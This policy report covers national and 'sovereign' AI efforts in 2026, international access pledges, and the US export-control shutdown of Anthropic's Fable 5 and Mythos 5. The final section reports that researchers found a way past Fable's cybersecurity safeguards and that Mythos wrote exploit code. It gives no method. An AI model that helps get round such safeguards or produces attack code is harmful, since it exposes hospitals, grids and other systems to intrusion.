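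Naver, which Korea excluded over a Chinese component, is now building Korean AI infrastructure largely with foreign money. AAP's *NAVER Partners with Brookfield and NVIDIA* reports that the investment firm Brookfield agreed to put up to $9 billion into a $10 billion Naver data-centre project, and that NVIDIA agreed to invest $1 billion. In June 2026 NAVER Cloud (2026) also announced that it had joined a coalition around NVIDIA's Nemotron models, with sovereign AI as the stated aim.

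### Switzerland's Apertus

In Switzerland, two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the Apertus model with the national supercomputing centre and first released it in September 2025. The Swiss AI Initiative, which runs the project, publishes the training data and code as well as the weights, so outsiders can investigate how a bias got into the model.

Apertus comes in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and its training data covers more than 1,000 languages. The team trained the larger model on about 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 NVIDIA chips in the public supercomputer Alps. Training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, four times as many as A.X K2, because Apertus uses every parameter for every token. At half an H100's peak speed and the same assumed rent of $4 an hour per chip, the computing would have cost about $14 million.

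The developers call Apertus competitive with the best open models of its size, but Kimi K3 is 40 times larger. In *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Ibrahim (2026) counts over four million downloads of Apertus and some practical uses, but finds that weaknesses on key tasks still hold it back. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one developer may download a model many times and never use it.

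The canton of Ticino uses a fine-tuned version of Apertus for in-house translation. In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton began offering Apertus 1.5 in its assistant, Lumo. *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) says this gives the researchers their first direct feedback from real-world use. Switzerland now has its own model weights, documented training data and a domestic company to serve the model, and relies on foreign suppliers mainly for chips.

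### Europe's computers and India's models

The European Union has concentrated on computing power. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, puts the EU's commitments at over €20 billion. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips, and five planned "gigafactories" were to have over 100,000 each by 2027.

If Jupiter's chips match an H100 and reach half their peak speed, the whole machine could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months. A gigafactory could do the same work in about three weeks. But scientists in many fields share Jupiter, and no EU institution is using all of it to train one model. Public computing lets European companies train models, but somebody still has to assemble a team and commit most of a machine to a single training run.

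India's IT ministry chose the company Sarvam AI to build a national model and gave it access to 4,096 H100 chips. That is eight times as many chips as SK Telecom planned to use for A.X K2, though they are of an older generation. Sarvam released models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in February 2026. Its main selling point is speech. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava et al., 2026) describes Sarvam's promise that a voice assistant will understand a caller's dialect and process the recording on Indian servers under Indian law. Such an assistant could matter more to a farmer who does not read English than a high score on a mathematics test.

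### What companies sell as sovereign AI

Most governments will buy at least part of what they need. Meinhardt and colleagues, at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, surveyed the products that NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and OpenAI market as sovereign. The products differ mainly in what the seller can still do after the sale.

| Offer | What the customer gains | What foreigners can still do |
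|---|---|---|
| Local storage | Stored files stay in the country | Process the data abroad, demand it from the provider, end the service |
| Local processing | Requests and answers stay there too | Demand data from the provider, change the model, end the service |
| Customer-held keys | The provider cannot read stored files without the key | End the service, and possibly see data during processing |
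| Cloud run by a local partner | A domestic company controls access | Withhold software updates, licences and new chips |
| Isolated installation | The system runs without a link to the provider | Withhold updates, repairs and new chips |
| National partnership | A local data centre or an adapted version of a hosted model | Keep the weights, change the terms, cancel the project |

Hosting data domestically gives limited legal protection on its own, because the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that an American company controls, even if it is stored abroad. Microsoft and AWS have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues take such promises as an admission that the companies remain exposed to American law.

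Customer-held encryption keys protect stored data better than data a model is processing. Microsoft lets customers keep their keys outside its cloud and revoke access at any time, but a chip has to decrypt a patient's record before a model can summarise it. "Confidential computing" narrows this gap with hardware that shields data from the machine's operator during processing. Neither method can keep the service running if the provider withdraws it.

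In a partner-run cloud, a domestic company stands between the customer and the American supplier. France has two such companies. S3NS, which the defence group Thales controls, uses Google's technology, and Bleu uses Microsoft's. Both have sought the French government's highest cloud-security qualification. AWS instead built a separate European cloud staffed by EU residents. Amazon still owns it through German subsidiaries, so Meinhardt and colleagues judge that it offers narrower legal protection.

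Isolated installations protect best against a sudden cut-off, and their main buyers are armed forces and intelligence agencies. Meinhardt and colleagues question how isolated some of these installations are. Even a fully isolated one becomes outdated without the supplier's updates, which matters a good deal when models improve every few months.

OpenAI had 18 national partnerships by June 2026, and about half involved its Stargate data-centre programme. Partner countries can adapt OpenAI's models to local languages and services, but cannot inspect or modify the underlying systems. OpenAI also shelved its British Stargate project on its own initiative, so a partnership can fail without a government order.

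NVIDIA offers buyers more ownership. It has helped set up complete AI data centres, which it calls "AI factories", in 25 countries, often with the national telephone company. It also publishes open-weight models. A country that has both can keep running them without NVIDIA's permission. However, switching to another maker's chips would mean rewriting a lot of software, and buying NVIDIA's next generation of chips may require an American export licence. Sovereign AI reportedly brings in about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of NVIDIA's revenue, which helps explain why its chief executive tells every country to build its own AI.

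Of these products, an isolated installation would best protect the Nairobi hospital's referral letters from a cut-off, but few hospitals could afford one.

Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these products more often shift dependence than remove it, and Tanner and colleagues conclude much the same about national programmes. Both groups work at institutions that take money from large American technology companies, and both advise governments to accept some reliance on foreign suppliers. Their institutions say that donors have no influence, and the Korean accounts independently support their conclusion.

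### Whether domestic control is worth the cost

Tanner and colleagues warn that national projects can duplicate one another and leave expensive machines underused. This objection is much stronger for some projects than for others. Spending a few million dollars on computing for a model like A.X K2 is a cheap way to train a country's engineers. A $3.5 billion attempt to catch up with the frontier is a much larger bet, and Choi's point that the frontier will have moved by next year applies fully to it.

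The weakness of national models matters less if a country knows what it wants them for. A-level performance is enough for translating cantonal paperwork, for example. The Stanford workshop memo separates tasks that need frontier AI from those for which "good enough" AI will do, and finds that many governments have not made this distinction.

Korea's science minister gives cybersecurity as a reason for the new frontier project. A power grid is harder to defend with a second-rate model when attackers have the best ones.

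Language is the most popular argument for national models, but the Korean results suggest some caution about it. Korean has a large written record online (SK Telecom's crawl came to 1.37 trillion tokens), and foreign developers have evidently trained models on it. The argument is probably stronger for languages with little text on the web, which commercial laboratories have less reason to support. Nigeria's government worked with the company Awarri on a model for such languages.

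Resilience is a better argument if people use the domestic model before they need it. A ministry that has never run its fallback will struggle to switch to it in the week a foreign provider leaves. This supports Korea's decision to weigh usability so heavily, even though the decision was hard on Motif.

A fallback also improves a country's bargaining position, because the country has less to fear from being cut off. Other sources of leverage include minerals, cheap energy, valuable data and a large market. According to the workshop memo, a country may be able to use such leverage only once, since suppliers will then look elsewhere. Countries with none of these assets have little to offer in return for assured access.

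The most serious objection is that a government that controls how a model is served can influence what the model refuses to discuss, and may be able to read what citizens ask it. Tanner and colleagues warn that sovereign systems can become tools of digital authoritarianism. Publishing the weights and data, as the Swiss did, lets outsiders check the model itself, but not what an operator adds to it or records. Domestic control moves power from a foreign company to people at home, and whether that democratises AI depends on who can hold those people to account.

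### Adapting open weights

A country can avoid most of the computation needed for training by starting from somebody else's open model. Suppose Kenya fine-tuned Kimi K3 on 10 billion tokens of Swahili and local medical text. The model has 104 billion active parameters, so this would take about 6 × 10²¹ operations, less than a two-hundredth of the number used to pre-train A.X K2. Fine-tuning a model that large would still need many more chips than serving it, so Kenya might sensibly choose a smaller one.

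Meinhardt and colleagues find that most companies that localise models already build on open weights, mainly American ones. They recommend open models as a way to reduce dependence at the model layer, but note that the hardware usually remains foreign. The case for open models is strong for a country that mainly wants to keep services running, because it gets a capable model at once and nobody can take it back.

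However, the country does not learn how to pre-train a model, and it usually cannot see the original training data. It also relies on foreign companies to keep publishing new models. If they stop, it can keep improving the last version it downloaded, but it will probably fall behind. Training a modest model at home offers some protection against that, and Korea's experience suggests that a rich country with good engineers can afford it.

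### A joint frontier model

A post on the OECD's site proposes that mid-sized economies train a frontier model together and then serve it separately. It compares training to writing a book and serving to printing copies. Writing the book costs the same however many people read it, so countries gain by sharing that cost, and each can then print as many copies as it needs. If every participating country held the weights, none could cut off another's access to the model.

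The post argues that the ingredients exist. It says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the available talent, because it includes people who have already moved to American companies. For data that cannot leave a country, the post suggests federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and shares only updates to the model. France's supercomputing agency and the University of Bristol are working on this, but the post concedes that such methods need sustained research.

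Its precedents are CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus. Both show that governments can share the cost of a project too expensive for any one of them. But a particle accelerator or an airliner stays useful for decades, while Korea's 95 per cent target looked out of date within about a year. A consortium would have to agree quickly on a budget, a site and a release policy, and again for the next model.

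The savings would also vary by country. According to the post, training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and this will rise to several billion within a few years. Korea has already set aside $3.5 billion on its own, so it may see little reason to share control. Smaller countries would gain more from a shared project, though they have less to contribute.

The workshop memo describes a looser alternative, a "third stack", in which middle powers agree on common standards and pool their purchases of open models and varied hardware. This would be cheaper than joint training but would need much the same cooperation. According to the memo, Washington might see an independent stack as a security problem and offer members separate deals to draw them away. A consortium that trained on American chips would be especially exposed to such offers.

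## February to July 2026: international pledges to widen access

Few countries could pay for a national model like South Korea's, and a joint model for mid-sized economies is still a proposal. In 2026 poorer countries received several offers of help instead. The two offers with the most signatures came from a summit in New Delhi in February and a ceremony in Shanghai in July.

### The New Delhi Declaration

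India hosted the AI Impact Summit from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the fourth in a series of government summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and the first in a developing country. The summit's New Delhi Declaration does not contain the word "safety". *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection from the think tank Carnegie India, traces how the summits' agenda moved from the extreme risks of frontier models to the use of AI in farming, health care and schools.

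The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Earlier counts are lower because some countries joined after the summit closed. Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, gave 88 on 21 February, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* gives 91. Some later accounts refer to 92 countries, apparently counting the two organisations as countries.

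China, Russia, the United States and Britain all endorsed the Declaration. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the statement from the previous summit, in Paris in 2025. India's diplomats deserve some credit for this, but the text also required very little of anyone. The endorsers "recognize the importance" of making AI resources cheaper and easier to get, so that all countries can "develop, adopt and deploy AI", but they name no amounts, deadlines or donors.

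### The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI

The summit's main document on access is a separate Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. It aims to promote access to "foundational AI resources", support innovation that suits local needs, and strengthen resilient AI ecosystems. The Declaration describes the Charter as voluntary and non-binding.

The endorsers of the Declaration only "take note of" the Charter, which in diplomatic language means they acknowledge it without adopting it. According to Singh and colleagues, 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the Charter, just over a quarter of the number that endorsed the Declaration.

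Saurabh Garg, a senior Indian official, chaired the working group of over 30 countries that produced the Charter. *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (Singh and Garg, 2026) identifies the foundational resources as compute, data, models and talent. This list covers everything needed to train a frontier model, but the Charter's aims apply only "while respecting national laws". Those laws include export controls, so a government could endorse the Charter and still refuse a chip export licence without contradicting itself.

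The working group also proposed MAITRI (Hindi for "friendship"), a platform through which countries would share these resources. Digital Watch's *Collaborative AI Network* reports that Garg described it as voluntary, modular and free of commitments. A country could, for example, contribute Swahili recordings without also contributing chips.

Garg took inspiration from India's public digital systems, such as the identity scheme Aadhaar and the payment network UPI, which many businesses use instead of building their own. The comparison works well for data and model weights, which cost almost nothing to copy, but less well for compute. A chip busy with one country's training run cannot do another's at the same time, and somebody has to pay for every extra hour of use.

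As of December 2026, no government appears to have announced any compute, models or money delivered under the Charter or through MAITRI.

### Company pledges and a proposed UN fund

Thirteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, made two voluntary commitments at the summit. They agreed to publish anonymous, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, and to improve how they test those systems in neglected languages and cultural settings. Better testing could help a hospital in Nairobi, for example, if it led to fewer mistakes in Swahili referral letters, but neither commitment includes access to chips or model weights.

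Singh and colleagues also count over $200 billion in investment announcements around the summit. Much of this was for data centres in India, so the total is a poor guide to access in countries that investors find less attractive. India set a target of 100,000 AI chips by the end of 2026. Digital Watch's *Democratizing AI Building Trustworthy Systems for Everyone* reports a wider commitment from Microsoft of $50 billion to bring AI to the Global South (roughly, the developing countries) by 2030, covering infrastructure, skills, languages, support for local innovation and data for policymakers. Because Microsoft sells cloud services, a data centre that it builds and owns in Kenya would be an investment as well as a form of help.

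The proposal closest to a transfer of resources came from the UN. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a brief from an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, describes Secretary-General António Guterres's call in New Delhi for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI. The fund would use voluntary contributions to pay for skills, data and affordable computing, to give every country a "minimum irreducible AI capacity".

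As a rough calculation, $3 billion would buy 100,000 H100 chips at an assumed $30,000 each, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or teaching. Split equally, the chips would come to about 750 for each of the 134 members of the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN. Running at half their peak speed, 750 H100s could do the pre-training for a model like Korea's A.X K2 in about seven weeks. At the same speed, those 750 chips would need more than eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations, while all 100,000 working as one cluster would need a little over three weeks.

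The fund could therefore plausibly pay for many countries to train modest models, or for all of them together to train one large model, but not both at once. In practice it would pay for less training than this, because the money must also cover data centres. South Centre cites industry estimates that building a data centre in Africa can cost 10 to 20 per cent more per megawatt than the global average, and that tropical climates raise maintenance costs.

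### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI organisation in July 2025, warning that AI could become a monopoly. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the signatories. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba, Venezuela and ten African countries. At least seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026).

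This arrangement is more formal than the Charter, with a founding agreement, members and a headquarters, but its aims are just as general. In its account of the agreement, the foreign ministry mentions international cooperation, global governance and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", but gives no figures for chips or money.

The 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization offered training, research partnerships and shared open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. At the conference that followed the signing, a speaker promised that China would provide open-source, high-performance models to the world, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026).

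That promise gives a country little reason to join. Moonshot published Kimi K3 eleven days after the signing, and people in non-member countries could download it as easily as people in member countries. The advantages of membership must therefore come from the training and partnerships, or from a say in whatever rules the organisation writes.

China gains more clearly, because it hosts a body where governments may settle AI standards and can present itself as the country that gives models away while the United States restricts chips. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes the choice in almost those terms, as one between a Chinese path of open source and development and an American path of export controls. The contrast oversimplifies both countries' records, since American companies also publish open models and China has its own export controls.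 Wider use of Chinese models would also give Chinese companies more customers for hosting and support.

Chinese President Xi Jinping proposed an open-source AI zone for the BRICS group of emerging economies at its New Delhi summit in September, according to AIthropology Lab's *खुला होना साझा होना नहीं है* (2026), whose title means "being open is not being shared". The proposal was more specific than his remarks on open-source AI in July. The summit's joint declaration did not adopt it, and members agreed only to general aims, such as making AI resources more available. China chairs BRICS in 2027 and will have another chance to persuade the other members.

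### Why countries share AI, and what they can share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, offers a way to compare these pledges. It defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits, and distinguishes three motives for it.

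One motive is inclusive growth, meaning higher incomes and better services in poorer countries. Another is self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs. The third is geopolitical interest. A country that leads in AI may share it to win allies or markets, or to persuade others to accept safety rules. As an example of sharing to promote safety rules, Dennis and colleagues cite the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s, which offered civilian nuclear technology alongside efforts to limit its dangers.

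They also distinguish three things a country or company can share:

- development resources, meaning compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods;
- access to finished systems, through applications, programming interfaces or open models;
- financial proceeds, such as part of AI companies' profits or of the tax on them.

A donor's motive affects what it offers. A donor who cares mainly about growth can subsidise a hosted service, because a patient benefits from a good referral letter wherever the model runs. If the aim is self-determination, the recipient needs chips, data and engineers that stay in the country. A government seeking influence has reason to prefer help it can withdraw, such as cloud credits. Dennis and colleagues list the ease of adjusting or withdrawing cloud access as an advantage for the provider, but warn that a sudden withdrawal could leave the recipient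 more vulnerable than if it had never received the help. They also warn about conditions attached to the help, such as a ban on developing competing models or a requirement to use one company's cloud.

| Offer | What it would share | Likely motives | Who would gain most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter and MAITRI | Development resources, if members volunteer them | Growth, self-determination | Local developers |
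| Thirteen companies' commitments | Better access to finished systems | Growth, the companies' sales | Speakers of neglected languages |
| Microsoft's $50 billion | Access, plus some skills and infrastructure | Growth, market share | Users and makers of local applications |
| Proposed UN fund | Development resources, if donors pay | Growth, self-determination | Local developers |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Open models, training, research partnerships | Self-determination for members, influence for China | Users and people who adapt models |

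None of these offers would share the financial proceeds of AI. This matters because money is the most flexible form of help, and a poor country might reasonably spend it on electricity first. Open models and cheap subscriptions are not much use to people who are offline. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and Dennis and colleagues put the share of people online in sub-Saharan Africa at only 37 per cent in 2023.

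Benefit sharing may also be unnecessary where the market already provides access. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in most countries by January 2025 without a treaty. This objection is fairly strong for hosted services in cities but weak for training compute, which no company has a commercial reason to give away.

### Whether the pledges change who can train models

So far, the pledges have done more for the use of AI than for its development. Kenya endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, but a Kenyan team that wanted to pre-train a large model in December 2026 would still have to find its own chips and money, as it would have in January. It could start from a better open model, but that would be because of Moonshot and other developers, which did not need a summit to publish their weights.

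*Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (Goodman, 2026) responds to a manifesto by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about giving everyone access to superintelligence. Goodman makes the general argument that control of compute is a form of power, just as control of secret weights is, and cites an estimate that a few American companies own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI compute. Sharing models does not change who owns that compute, but it does let more people adapt and serve models. That is a real gain in the democratisation of development, one of the four senses of democratisation that Seger and colleagues distinguish.

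Other critics think the pledges could do harm. In *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future*, Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) call the Declaration symbolic at best. At worst, they argue, it encourages "openwashing", in which small countries build up open data and software in good faith and large companies then absorb both into closed products. They contrast the Declaration's lack of concrete commitments with recent trade agreements, including one between the United States and India, that oblige governments to reduce barriers to foreign digital services and protect trade secrets. If they are right, developing countries have made firm promises to the technology companies' home governments and received vague ones in return.

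At the New Delhi summit, Martin Tisné warned of "white elephant" data centres that would stand underused and wanted more spending on open-source software and data management, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*. A country that received 750 chips would also gain little if it lost most of the people able to use them. Dennis and colleagues cite a finding that, as of 2022, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there.

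Defenders of the Charter reply that governments have to agree on aims before they can agree on who pays. Garg thinks the real work begins now. Two officials of India's national AI programme, quoted in The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes 'democratic diffusion' of technology*, see wider access to compute and data as the way for developing countries to move from "AI takers" to "AI makers". The Bletchley declaration of 2023 is a decent precedent for agreeing on aims first, since it was also non-binding and several governments went on to set up and fund institutes for testing AI models.

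But those governments were paying for their own institutes, in their own interests. The Charter depends on the countries and companies with the most compute paying for other people's, and some of them regard their lead as a matter of national security. Dennis and colleagues expect them to be reluctant, and add that sharing development resources could intensify a race by bringing lagging countries closer to the leaders. Even South Centre, which is positive about the summit, wants concrete commitments, finance and technology transfer to follow.

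The pledges may have done a little more to democratise governance. India set the agenda of a summit that richer countries had previously led, and the UN has created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in which every member state can take part. Any country can also join the Shanghai organisation. These all give governments a place to speak, but none gives Kenya a vote on whether an American or Chinese company releases a model, or on whether the US government lets Kenyans use it.

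## April to August 2026: the US government decides who may use hosted frontier models

Before 2026, the companies that ran hosted frontier models largely decided which foreigners could use them. OpenAI blocked customers in China on its own initiative, and the January 2025 rule controlled closed weights but did not restrict ordinary use. Over about four months in 2026, the US government took over much of that decision. The change began with a model that Anthropic considered too good at hacking to sell to everyone.

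### Mythos and the June executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, giving access only to organisations it had selected through a programme called Project Glasswing. They were to use the model to defend software and networks. Wider access would depend on whether Anthropic could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The caution was understandable, given that Mythos later took 31 minutes in tests to write attack code for a known flaw in the core of Windows.

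Anthropic then extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI had a similar programme, Daybreak. A foreign bank that wanted the best tool for finding vulnerabilities in its systems therefore had to persuade an American company to trust it with access.

By May 2026, President Trump's staff were considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see each model first but have no power to block it.

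Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, came close to that position. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and then to the public. The order applies to "covered frontier models", a category based on ability in cyberattack and defence. Officials had until 1 August to set up a classified test for the category, and Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* notes that the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified.

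Participation was voluntary, and nothing in the order could be read as authorising mandatory licences or approvals. The Congressional Research Service saw a gap, since a developer could decline to take part. Ten days later the Commerce Department showed that it had another way to stop a release.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to Glasswing partners.

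At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model, or letting any foreign person use one, anywhere in the world. That included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers that they had found a way past some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards.

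American customers could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone that evening. It left its other models running. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, presumably because it had few users and Anthropic could name them all.

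On the same day, OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 series. At the government's request, it limited access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company called this a short-term step towards broader release in the coming weeks. According to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, officials approved those users one by one. OpenAI had received no public export order, but it had seen a competitor receive one and the consequences that followed.

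The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the decision to security commitments from the company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists these commitments as earlier government access to important models and their safeguards, faster warnings about weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

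| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Anthropic's customers worldwide | Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | US organisations that the government had approved |
| From 1 July | Anthropic's customers worldwide | Approved US organisations, while Anthropic negotiated for its other partners |

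Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government over when its foreign partners could regain access to Mythos 5, even after the licence requirement had ended. By July the company was treating official approval as necessary whether or not a regulation required it.

### Whether using a model is an export

Export law had never worked this way before. The theory behind the letter has four steps, and the last is the weakest.

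The Bureau of Industry and Security used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company of a new licence requirement. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. The bureau had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. In July its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the letters, unlike licence applications, do not require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026).

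Lutnick's letter cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that a model with such hacking skills could plausibly interest those services, but finds no precedent for using a rule about a few countries to restrict every foreign person.

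The government could reply that users in China and Russia would have evaded a narrower order, as Chinese developers had evaded OpenAI's limits. That is a practical reason for a broad order, but a court might still ask the government to show where the regulation permits one.

The model must also be something the law controls. The regulations cover "technology", meaning information required for the development, production or use of another item. Lawyers have suggested three ways of fitting an AI model into that definition.

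The weights fit best. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), by a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls them "the actual technology item itself". But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on them would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards.

A second possibility is that the model's answers count as technology, since an answer could contain the information someone needs to build a hacking tool. Just Security argues that frontier models can probably produce such controlled information, but that the rules suit single transfers between known parties much better than an open-ended series of answers to users who may be anonymous. The letter instead named the two models as the controlled items, and did not identify any tool that they were necessary for building.

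The last possibility is to treat the whole running model as technology. Mayer Brown says Commerce had never done so. The regulations' definition of technology does mention "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996. The January 2025 entry for closed weights could not have filled the gap, because it did not cover asking a model questions. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, wrongly treats that entry as already rescinded.

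Even if Fable is controlled technology, the government has to show that letting someone use it counts as exporting it. When a doctor at the Nairobi hospital sends Fable a patient's record and gets back a summary, only text crosses the border. A Kenyan nurse on a temporary visa might do the same in Boston. The "deemed export" rule treats releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country, so the answer there depends on whether Anthropic has "released" Fable to the nurse.

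Commerce's past statements suggest that export law does not cover remote use. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that foreigners' remote use of software on a provider's servers is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies relied on these opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website when the letter went out. A 2016 rule added that technology is not released merely because someone could access it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to remote use, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

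The government's best answer is distillation, which lets a foreign laboratory extract some of a model's ability through access alone. The Harvard essay makes the good point that programmers can also, with much effort, reconstruct something like the source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs. If the possibility of extraction does not make sharing a program count as a release, it is hard to see why it should for giving access to a model. The nurse's handful of questions would extract almost nothing in any case.

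The essay also considers the president's sanctions powers, which the Treasury already uses to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the statute that grants these powers exempts "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify.

Rozenshtein was more favourable to the government than the Harvard essay was, and called the government's authority at least plausible on its face. But he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter, and he too doubted that remote use is an export. On the published text, the government has a reasonable case for controlling who handles the weights. Its case for controlling who queries the model is poor, and it was this control that shut the service down.

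### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for drafting and managing legal cases, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It had been building Fable 5 into its products. TechRadar's *'Way out of line': The US government is being sued* explains that the company lost access because it employs developers who work from Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

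Legion asked the court to vacate the order. It argued that no entry on the control list covers access to a hosted model, and that the government had exceeded both its authority under the export statute and the limits on its emergency powers. The complaint did not target Anthropic, because Legion accepted that the company had only obeyed the order.

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later, which removed most of what Legion wanted a judge to stop. No court appears to have ruled on the theory by December 2026, so the government is free to try it again, and companies with foreign customers don't know whether it would succeed.

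### Whether the order was justified

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence. According to Rozenshtein's summary of his account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government showed officials the weakness, the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said that the weakness made a "cyber weapon" operable and that the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Kessler told Congress that the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call".

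Fable had been on sale for three days, and its makers expected people to keep attacking its safeguards. If officials honestly believed that one attack had succeeded, they could reasonably conclude that a pause of a few weeks would do much less harm than a wave of intrusions into hospitals and power grids.

Anthropic disputed the facts. It gave the same tasks to other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, identified the same software flaws. In the one case where Fable had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do it too, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. This comparison applies to a closed model the marginal-risk test that Kapoor and colleagues proposed for open ones. If the results are right, the shutdown removed an ability that attackers could get elsewhere, including from Moonshot, a Chinese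 company that the letter did not bind.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own product and had a great deal of money at stake. A defender of the order could also argue that a technique that worked on easy examples might work on harder ones. Anthropic answered that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. It also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government has not published an evaluation that shows otherwise, so for now Anthropic has the stronger argument.

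For two weeks, the order also stopped Glasswing partners from using Mythos to find flaws in important systems before attackers did. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that the shutdown did not improve safety, and calls export control the "least answerable instrument" the administration had. The June exemption partly addressed the problem by restoring Mythos to American organisations that run critical infrastructure, but it did not help defenders elsewhere.

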